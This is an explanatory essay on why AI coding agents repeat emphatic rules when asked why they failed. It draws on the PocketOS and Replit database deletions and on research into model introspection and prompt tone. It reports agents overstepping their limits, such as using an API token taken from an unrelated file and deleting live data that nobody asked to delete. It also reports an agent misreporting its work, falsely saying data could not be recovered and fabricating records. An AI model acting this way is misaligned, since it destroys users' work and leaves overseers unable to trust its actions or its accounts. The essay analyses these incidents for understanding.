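# Why AI agents repeat emphatic instructions when asked to explain their failures

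## What do agents say when asked why they failed?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text, but the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to another company's service. An agent takes many steps, often without anyone approving each one. Users and companies steer agents with written instructions. Emphatic instructions signal their importance through capitals, exclamation marks, swearing or words such as NEVER and CRITICAL, but agents sometimes break them anyway.

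When a user asks an agent why it failed, the agent answers in fluent prose. In a few published cases, the answer repeats the rule the agent broke. The best known of these answers opens with a line of capitals and profanity that appears to come from the agent's own instructions. Parroting means repeating instructions, word for word or nearly so, when asked for an explanation.

When an agent is asked why it failed, its answer is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of an action given after the action. The answer may contain a compliance report, which states which rules the agent kept and which it broke. It may also contain a causal explanation, which states what made the agent act as it did. A driver who admits to doing 50 in a 30 zone has given an accurate compliance report but no causal explanation. People who ask an agent "why?" usually want the cause, but much of what they get is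 a compliance report.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live records. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who described the sequence of events a day after the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

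The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details one program presents to another. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises software to give orders to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage. Railway's system carried out the request with no confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count and erased both the production database, which was on the volume, and the volume's backups.

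Crane says the event happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on April 23, which makes the date April 24, 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the same date in *Incident 1469*.

PocketOS got its data back, and accounts that still describe a permanent loss rely on early reports. In his original post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup with large gaps, and that Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, records significant data loss and mentions no recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post of April 27 in which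 Crane relays news of the recovery from Railway's chief executive. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer was running again "with all their data". Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the old route into the system that the agent used had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

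Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab describes four levels of access and says this token had the broadest, though he concedes that Railway's screens did not make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, the token is a large part of how a task in staging could destroy live data.

### What the agent answered

Crane writes that he asked the agent why it did it. He paraphrases his question but prints the agent's answer, which he presents as verbatim.

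The agent opens with a quotation, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and says that guessing is exactly what it did. It admits that it guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it did not verify this, check whether several environments shared the volume's identifier, or read Railway's documentation. It then quotes what it calls the "system rules", which tell it never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is the program most developers use to track versions of their code, and the rule's examples are a forced push and a hard reset, either of which can wipe out earlier work. The agent argues that deleting a database volume is far worse than a forced push, that nobody had asked for any deletion, and that it should have consulted the user or found a harmless solution. It ends with "I violated every principle I was given"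 and a list of four failings: guessing, running a destructive action without a request, acting without understanding the action, and not reading the documentation.

Most of this answer is a compliance report, and some of it is well supported. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone requested a deletion, and the command he prints was plainly destructive. But the git rule covers git commands, and the deletion was a web request to Railway that did not involve git. The rule applies only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable, since whoever wrote the rule would presumably have objected to the deletion too. The closing list is also broader than the evidence offered for it. Guessing and unrequested destruction match the two quoted lines, but the agent cites no rule about reading a supplier's documentation. Crane took the reply, which quotes only two rules, as an admission that the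 agent had broken every safety rule it had.

The agent also never mentions the token in its answer. It made the deletion possible by taking a credential from an unrelated file and using it for a purpose its owner had not intended, and both Crane and Abdelwahab feature this step prominently in their accounts. A thorough list of what went wrong would surely include it. Perhaps no instruction in PocketOS's setup covered borrowed credentials, so the agent had no line to quote, but this is only a guess without the full set of rules.

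The agent does give two causes in its answer. It says that it assumed the deletion would stay within staging, and that it acted to "fix" the credential mismatch. Both are plausible, but neither can be checked from Crane's post, because he published the command and the later answer but none of the text the agent produced between encountering the mismatch and sending the request. Crane's own account also puts "fix" in quotation marks, so the standard story of the agent's motive, which newspapers then repeated, may itself come from the agent's answer. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, a short item in The Verge, made roughly this point when it advised some skepticism because the chatbot had reported some of the details itself.

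Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot cannot actually confess to anything, and that people who have just watched one take part in a serious mistake shouldn't expect it to assign blame accurately. It adds that such a forceful confession would raise the suspicion that the human was at fault. That last point is more a joke than an argument, but it separates the answer's tone from its accuracy. Crane conflates the two by presenting the confession as the agent "on the record, in writing."

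### Who wrote the quoted lines?

At each step, a model works from its context, which is all the text that the software passes to it: instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The context is also the most obvious thing for a model to draw on when it explains itself.

An agent's context contains instructions from several sources. The company that built the product places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation begins. Users and teams add rule files, text files of standing instructions for a coding agent, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The user also types instructions during the work. Crane says that the rules the agent referred to are consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, but he does not say which source either line came from. Gizmodo says only that both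 lines were "apparently" instructions.

The evidence for the git rule is better. In *Claude Code Default Git Instructions*, David Crespo (2026) extracted the git instructions that Anthropic builds into Claude Code, its coding agent. The extract dates from March 5, seven weeks before the deletion. In it, the prompt for a command that saves code and submits it for review contains the rule exactly as the PocketOS agent quoted it, including the examples in brackets. The general git instructions in the same version contain a longer variant with different examples.

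An earlier comparison, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), shows that Anthropic added a shorter form of the rule in September 2025, under the heading "Git Safety Protocol", along with several other lines beginning with NEVER. Anthropic was making the rest of the prompt less emphatic at the time. It removed "VERY IMPORTANT" from several rules and replaced a command that the model "MUST" answer in fewer than four lines with a remark about how long a concise answer generally is.

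The git rule is therefore vendor text, most likely written by Anthropic. It is unclear how it reached the PocketOS agent, because PocketOS was running Cursor, not Claude Code. Cursor may use the same sentence in its system prompt, which would fit Crane's remark. Somebody at PocketOS may have copied it into a rule file. A Claude model could conceivably even have reproduced the sentence from its training, without having it anywhere in its context. Only the full context would settle this, and Crane did not publish it.

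The profane line has no comparably documented source. The extracts from Claude Code use words like NEVER and CRITICAL but contain no profanity, which is more likely in a developer's private file than in a commercial product. The agent's answer also uses the phrase "system rules" only for the git rule, which it introduces with "On top of that", as if the line about guessing came from somewhere else. Someone at PocketOS probably wrote the line in a rule file or an earlier message, but Crane's post does not confirm this. The post also leaves open the possibility that the line was in the question he put to the agent after the deletion. In that case, the agent was responding to a reproach, not recalling a standing rule.

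Even a full printout of the context might not show who wrote each instruction. In *Cursor hidden rules*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user complains that instructions such as "MUST run commands" appeared under the label "user_rules", though the user had never written them. The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, explains that these are built-in instructions for the agent mode and that the label is a structural marker for the model, which doesn't indicate who wrote the text beneath it. A model that relied on the label would attribute the company's rules to the user. The user was running a version of Cursor built on April 19, 2026, five days before the PocketOS deletion.

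Wording is no more reliable a guide, because the same phrases appear in both users' and vendors' instructions. In another complaint on the forum, *Critical Bug Report*, a Cursor agent that had been asked to fix a bug saved and uploaded code changes on its own, despite an instruction in its stored memory, "NEVER commit changes unless explicitly asked". The same sentence was in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code until the September 2025 revision. Users borrow from vendors, vendors respond to users' complaints, and models help both write their rule files.

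### Other deletions

The case most similar to PocketOS happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin of the software business community SaaStr was trying out the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment", said it had "panicked", and admitted that it had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

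In both the Replit and PocketOS answers, the agent harshly condemns its own conduct, quotes a rule and describes the cause in words that fit a flustered employee. Unlike the PocketOS rule, the Replit directive has no capitals or swearing as SFist prints it. This is weak evidence, since a news report can standardize typography. But if the original was equally plain, the agent repeated a rule that was not emphatic, so a rule does not have to be emphatic for an agent to parrot it.

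The Replit agent also made a claim that somebody could check, which is rare in these stories. It told Lemkin that the data was beyond recovery. Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database* reports that the deletion took place on July 18 and removed records for 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that on July 19 Lemkin found that Replit's rollback function restored all of them. SFist and Particle.news both describe the false statement, along with data the agent had fabricated, as part of an attempted cover-up. That reading assumes the agent had the correct information and withheld it, which the screenshots do not establish. An agent that had never tested the rollback function could have made the same claim just as confidently. The agent used the same contrite tone for this false claim as for its correct admission that it had ignored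 a directive.

The agents' replies in the autumn 2026 cases look different, at least as quoted in headlines. In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a since-deleted Reddit post. Two days later the site ran a piece by Sead Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, and that quotation is only an apology. In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus after asking Claude to renumber pages, though he later recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's reply in its headline: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

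Neither quotation contains a rule, but the two cases count as failures without parroting only if the agents had an emphatic rule to repeat, and it is unclear whether either did. Renumbering pages is the kind of chore that people hand over without writing any rules first. An agent with no instruction about deletion in its context has nothing to quote, so its apology would not show how agents treat emphatic text. The agent's reply to Baude, "You're right to be angry", does show another kind of responsiveness, since it most likely answers an angry message. A reader who sees only the headline cannot tell how much of the reply's contrition came from the way he worded his complaint.

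Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a very short explanation in its headline, "Sorry, typo". This is a thin apology, but it explains the failure better than the long PocketOS confession in one respect, because it names a specific mechanical error that someone could look for in the command. The headline also suggests what the error was, saying that the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. The headline of another Tom's Hardware article, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, cites a collision between variables in the code and an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, shortly before the deletion. An engineer would want causes like these, and none of them is a rule.

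In other cases, the complainant reports giving an emphatic instruction that the agent then broke. Crane's post recalls a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. In another forum complaint, *Bug Report*, a user describes an agent running Composer-1 that changed files despite a repeated order in capitals to explain every change first, then destroyed unsaved work while trying to undo its changes. These reports would be the natural place to look for parroting because they record both the instruction and the violation, but they mostly leave out what the agents answered when asked why. *Critical Bug Report* also reads much like a model's output, with tick marks, crosses and a numbered hypothesis about why "memory retrieval" failed. If an agent drafted the complaint, its quotation of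 the capitalised rule is itself an instance of parroting, but the published text doesn't show whether one did.

### How these cases reach the public

The evidence consists of a handful of stories, and several filters lie between them and the full run of agent failures.

Most agent failures are never published. A user who restores a deleted file within a minute is unlikely to post about it, and many users will fix the damage without asking the agent for reasons. Some of those who do ask will get an answer as short as "Sorry, typo" and move on. The people who publish have usually lost something, and they choose what to show. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post blaming Cursor and Railway, and a written confession from Cursor's agent helps his case. The quotation can still be accurate, but it became public because it was so damning, and nobody knows how many duller answers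 went unpublished.

The press then selects again, favouring emphatic answers. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* notes that the PocketOS story went viral on X, and the agent's answer was a large part of its appeal. Crane put the confession in his title. The AI Incident Database lists three press reports of the incident, and the headline of PC Gamer's includes the line about violating every principle. One headline about the September case opens with the agent's apology, and the headline about Baude's lost notes also quotes the agent's reply. An editor will readily choose a profane outburst in capitals over a paragraph about token permissions, so emphatic language is more likely to be published whether or not agents tend to use it.

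The texts are also imperfect. A screenshot or pasted answer leaves out the context that produced it, including the question. Gizmodo noted the broken spacing and punctuation in the PocketOS answer, which are unusual for a chatbot and suggest that the text lost its formatting between Crane's screen and his post. Each story gives only one answer, and a language model can answer the same question differently if asked twice, so one striking reply may not be typical even of the agent that gave it.

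People tend to write rules in capitals about things that have already gone wrong. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* observes that the new git rules read like responses to real incidents, and "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" sounds like it was written by someone whose agent had guessed before. Emphatic rules therefore cluster around the failures that users later ask about. When an agent deletes a database on a wrong assumption and then quotes a rule against guessing, it may have quoted the rule because the wording was emphatic. It may equally have quoted it because it was the most relevant rule available, and would have done the same if the rule had been in lower case. We can't tell which explanation is right from these incidents, because none includes a comparison with the same rule in plain wording.

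No known study has measured how often agents repeat an emphatic rule when asked why they failed. To measure this, researchers would have to collect failures in which the rule was demonstrably in the context, ask every agent the same neutral question, and count the answers that repeated the rule. They would also need to do the same with a matching set of plainly worded rules for comparison.

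## What can a model consult when it explains an earlier action?

An agent produces its explanation of a failure the same way it produces everything else. When a user types "why did you do that?", the software adds the question to the end of the context and passes the whole context to the model. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word (unrelated to the API token in the PocketOS case). The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each token depends on those before it, so an answer that happens to start with an apology will tend to continue as one.

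The context may not be a complete record of the session. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer or act, and some products remove it afterwards. An agent that wrote "this might touch production" and went ahead anyway could lose the only written record of its doubt. When a session gets too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which can keep the fact that the agent deleted a volume but drop the error message that came before it. Software may also shorten long tool results. An agent that hands part of the work to another agent often gets back only a brief report.

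Instructions tend to survive all this because the software resends the system prompt at every step, and usually the rule files too. When a user asks for reasons, the model may still have all the rules but be missing much of the record of the action.

### The transcript-only argument

In *Why You Can’t Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* (August 2025), the technology journalist Benj Edwards argues that people ask a model what happened because they would ask a person, but that the model will probably make something up by predicting plausible text. His example is Replit's agent, which wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

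One commenter on the PocketOS case argued that the agent had no memory of having done anything and was only extending a file of text. The commenter wrote that a different model given the same file would make up an answer too.

A model has privileged access if it has information about its own processing that an outside reader of the text lacks. Researchers can test for this by asking a second model to explain the same action from the same text. If the second model explains it equally well, the first has shown no privileged access.

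Even if the argument is right, a model's explanation can still be correct. A stranger can often work out what went wrong by reading a transcript, and so can a model. The agent that answered "Sorry, typo" needed to see only the command it had issued. But on this view, a model's explanation deserves only as much trust as one from a stranger who had read the same transcript.

### What carries over besides the words

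A model carries over more than words from one step to the next. For every token in the context, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier pieces of text when producing the next one, works on these activations. Software normally caches the results that attention needs. If the cache is gone, the same model can recompute them from the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

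When the PocketOS agent answered Crane, it may therefore have had access to information that a reader of the transcript would not have. Suppose that while it wrote the deletion request, its activations represented the volume as belonging to staging, although this appeared nowhere in the transcript. Attention could carry that information forward to the answer. A different model reading the same transcript would compute different activations, which might not represent the volume that way.

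A model can recompute the activations from an earlier action only if the text and the model stay the same. If the product has removed the agent's earlier thinking, the model recomputes the activations for the command without that thinking and gets different ones. If the product has switched models since the action, the new model computes its own activations for the old model's words, so it is in the position of an outside reader.

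None of this shows that models use such information when they explain themselves. That is hard to test, because a researcher reading a self-report normally has no independent record of the model's internal state to compare it with.

### Anthropic's concept-injection experiments

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic avoided this problem by inserting the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread in that model. He could then add the vector to the model's activations in one layer without changing the text.

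The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials, and was then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report a detection before it named the concept, and then name it correctly. The order matters because a model with a bread vector in its activations will tend to mention bread even if it hasn't detected the injection, and could then infer the injection from its own words.

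Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The PocketOS agent ran on a later model, Opus 4.6, which he did not test.

In one hand-picked example, Lindsey made a vector by comparing the activations for text in capitals with those for a control prompt. When he injected it, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey warns may be an embellishment. Capitals therefore leave a trace inside the model that it can at least sometimes name.

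Lindsey ran several controls to check whether an injection merely pushes the model towards saying yes. When he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the model did not say yes more often. Random vectors worked much less well, prompting reports in 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. In another variant, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections.

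Another experiment comes closer to asking an agent about something it did. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word it thought about, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally answered that it was an accident. But when he added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the forced word, the model more often answered that it had intended the word. Adding the vector at the follow-up question instead did not have a similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the model's answer must have depended on activations from before the forced word.

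This is good evidence that a model can consult more than the transcript, but an explanation that draws on a real internal state can still give the wrong cause. When Opus 4.1 accepted the forced word as its own, its answer drew on such a state, but it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. When he left out the explanation of the set-up and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. A user who asks an agent "why?" gives it no such preparation either. Lindsey used only a few prompts, his vectors may carry unintended meanings as well, and injection puts a model in a situation it never encounters in training. He suggests that several narrow mechanisms could explain the results even if the model has no general ability to inspect its own processing.

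### Replications and objections

In his main experiment, Lindsey kept the vector in place while the model answered, so the model could have been reacting to an ongoing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked about it. With no background information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

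Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found a strong signal of the injection in the model's later layers, but it faded in the last two or three. A model can therefore carry information about its earlier processing and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. But the prompt's effect was inconsistent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of three smaller models at one of ten positions in a text and asked the models which position, if any, had changed. Average accuracy on the altered texts ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing. In each model, one or two attention heads, the units that carry out attention, helped to select the position that the model reported. When the researchers redirected these heads to another position, the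 model tended to report that position instead. Attention can thus carry information about earlier activations into a later answer, as the reply to the transcript-only argument requires.

A model can detect that something has changed without being able to identify what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. In the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones often took longer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then name it with a common, concrete word. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*,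 which Lindsey co-wrote, also found largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and for naming it. An agent explaining a failure could similarly detect that something went wrong but give a stock account of what it was.

Models that seem to detect an injected concept may be responding to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when given "manipulated prompt" as a third option, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. If they are responding to anything unusual, a model could report the effect of a striking piece of text as if it were something in its own processing.

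*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that small models have the yes-bias Lindsey checked for, with an injection making them more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. This did not happen in the large Claude models.

In other experiments, models did not report information that was present in their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the processing of eight open models and asked each whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance, although a simple classifier trained on the activations of two of them detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar result with an injected state representing pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it without error, but when simply asked, it reported the state barely more often than in the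 controls.

Zou and colleagues had some success with models in the same size range as Ferrara's, so model size alone cannot explain why Ferrara found nothing. Zou and colleagues first chose the concepts, layer and strength that worked best for each model, which Ferrara did not do to the same extent. Such tuning seems to matter a great deal, and a user asking about a deleted database cannot do it.

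The successes may also be weak evidence that models can explain their actions. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that in 89.6% of trials, OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences they had altered. But even in networks with random, untrained weights, a simple classifier could use the activations to locate the change well above chance. Information about where a change occurred is therefore easy to extract, and a model that can report it may still be unable to explain its own reasoning.

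All these studies introduce an artificial disturbance, whereas the cause of a real failure arises in the model's ordinary processing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how each would behave if the prompt were different. Each model was trained separately on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This test is similar to the commenter's thought experiment, and the result for these two models matched the commenter's expectation.

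*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites other studies in which methods that use only text did as well as methods that read activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Easy text, elusive causes

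A model can consult the text in its context much more easily, and that text readily affects what models report about themselves. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which four leading commercial models were given a tool whose description promised relief. Changing only the description, while the tool's response stayed neutral, shifted the models' self-reports about as much as changing both the description and the response.

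A model can copy an instruction word for word as long as the instruction is still in its context. The cause of an action may not be available in this way, because it may lie in reasoning that the product has removed or in activations that the model does not use when it answers. Chance may also be part of the cause if the software picked an unlikely token, and the transcript shows only the token it picked.

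When the PocketOS agent answered Crane, its context most likely included the line about guessing, but may not have included the agent's reason for using a credential from an unrelated file. This difference helps explain why an answer would contain rules instead of causes. It doesn't explain why the answer would open with the rule about guessing, since any plainly worded rules in the context were just as available to quote.

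## Do capitals, swearing and forceful wording change how a model treats an instruction?

People write rules in capitals because they expect capitals to work. Capitals might draw more of the model's attention to a rule as it processes the context, change how well the model performs its task, or make the model more likely to obey. Researchers have studied these effects in separate experiments, and finding one doesn't establish the others. A rule can stand out in the context and still not change what the model does in the situation the rule was written for. This happened with the PocketOS agent if the line about guessing was in its context from the start.

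### Capitals and attention

A model receives text as tokens rather than letter shapes, and "never" and "NEVER" are different tokens. If capitals signal importance to a model, the model must have learned this from its training text, where people use capitals for warnings, headings and shouting.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have learned this convention. They took questions from standard benchmarks, found the words in the prompt that matched the correct answer, and changed only the case of the letters. In one version, those words were in capitals and everything else was in lower case. In others, the words were in alternating case ("tArGeT"), the whole text was in capitals, or the words were in lower case and the surrounding text was in capitals. They tested nine language models and four models that also process images.

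For each token, an attention head divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens available to it, so a phrase that gets more weight leaves less for the rest. Dillitzer and colleagues measured how much went to the answer while the model processed the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, capitals raised the answer's share by about 2 percentage points, a large change given that the share started at about 6% on one of the benchmarks. Alternating case had a stronger effect, up to 2.8 points, and capitalising only the first letter of each word had almost no effect. All seven language models without a thinking phase showed the same general pattern.

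A token can draw more attention without having more influence on the answer. An attention weight shows how heavily a head draws on a token, but not what information the head takes from it or whether later layers use that information. In this study, alternating case drew the most attention but lowered the models' scores, by almost 14 percentage points at most. Capitals usually improved scores. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, they raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 29.6% to 44.4%.

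The researchers had capitalised the correct answer, so a model could do better simply by choosing the option that stood out. The result suggests that models treat capitals as a hint about which text matters. It does not show that capitals help a model follow a rule, because a model that is editing files has not been asked to pick out a phrase from its context. Explaining a failure is more like the benchmark task.

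Capitals barely affected the two language models with a thinking phase. They raised the answer's share of attention by 0.16 percentage points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and by 0.05 in gpt-oss-20b, and accuracy mostly stayed within half a point of its usual level. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the thinking phase filters out the effect of letter case. This could explain the steady accuracy, but it poorly explains the attention figures, because the researchers report measuring attention before the model generated its first token, when no thinking had happened yet. Differences in training seem a more likely cause, though the study didn't test this.

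The finding matters because many current agents run on reasoning models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, can think more about harder requests, and thinking is always on in several newer Claude models. If the result for the two small reasoning models also holds for these much larger ones, capitals may do little to redirect their attention. However, two models are limited evidence, and Lindsey's concept-injection work suggests that capitals do change the internal activity of a large Claude model.

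### Naming the word that stands out

Dillitzer and colleagues also ran a test closer to asking an agent to explain itself. They collected 500 bland sentences, varied the letter case of one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the single word that had received its "primary focus".

The model named the chosen word in 12.6% of the sentences with ordinary casing, and in 93.0% when that word was in capitals and the rest in lower case. The effect depended on contrast, as the figure was only 10.8% when the whole sentence was in capitals and 35.0% when alternating case surrounded the capitalised word. Capitals on every other line of a rule file would probably lose some of their effect too, although the researchers tested only single sentences.

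In this test, a small model asked what it had focused on usually named whatever stood out most from the surrounding text. They read this as a sign that the model's reports match its internal processing, because capitals also shifted its attention. But the model could have answered without privileged access to that processing. Anybody shown a sentence with one word in capitals and asked which word got the most focus would name that word, and a different model probably would too.

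### Rudeness and accuracy

Much of the popular belief that being harsh with a model improves its answers comes from a short paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). *Mind Your Tone* tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five versions from very polite to very rude. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% when very polite to 84.8% when very rude.

On a 50-question test, a difference of four percentage points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times, which evens out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't correct for anything unusual about the questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key. The very rude versions opened with insults such as "Hey gofer, figure this out", and none of the examples in the paper contains a swear word.

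The result did not hold up well in a larger study with the same main title. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the original test on GPT-4o and found 82.2% accuracy for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. Neutral prompts, which had been in the middle the first time, came last with 80.4%. The study then used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats. GPT-4o scored 81.0% with very polite prompts and 81.2% with very rude ones. Only threats made a statistically significant difference from neutral wording, lowering its score by about 2 points.

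The best tone varied among the other models in that study. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher with a threatening prompt (90.7%) than with a neutral one (89.4%), while the threatening prompt lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 82.4% to 71.2%. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by about 10 points, more than any other tone did.

Independent researchers had already found little benefit in rudeness. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on about 1,400 questions from six subjects, using some of the same polite and insulting openings. In 27 of the 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, the polite or neutral version scored higher, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exceptions were in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about 3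 points lower with rude prompts than with neutral ones. Gemini showed no significant effect in any subject. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most differences faded, though a few small ones remained.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of longer answers rather than accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is a narrower measure. It covered 22,500 prompts and responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, scored on qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best style varied by language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The effect of a rude message could also depend on whether the earlier conversation had been polite or hostile.

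Tone may affect the length of an answer more than its correctness. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) asked four models to reason step by step through 570 MMLU questions. The prompts opened in one of seven tones, and the openings were roughly equal in length. Accuracy varied by less than 3 points across tones in every model, while answer length varied far more. In Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the tone that produced the shortest answers led to 44.3% fewer tokens than the tone that produced the longest.

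Part of that difference may come from what the prompts asked for rather than their tone. The "rude" opening told the model not to give "any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter, so a model that followed either literally would write less. The same problem affects research on forceful wording in general, because an angry version of a sentence usually contains different instructions too.

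These effects are unstable. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in the earlier study, but in the step-by-step study it scored 86.9% when threatened and 86.4% with a neutral prompt. The wording of the threat and the instructions both changed between the studies, so either could be responsible. One possibility is that the wording around a question disturbs a model more when it must answer at once, because it has no chance to recover by working through the problem. If so, agents would be less sensitive, since they usually write a good deal before they act.

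### Swearing

The swear word in "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" makes the rule more emphatic but doesn't insult anyone. Studies in which a prompt calls the model stupid therefore provide little evidence about the effect of this kind of swearing.

The closest evidence on profanity comes from *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which added a single word to the end of each of 900 questions in science, arithmetic and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), mildly negative, insulting or strongly profane. The study used 100 words of each type and tested seven models, which had to answer with a single token.

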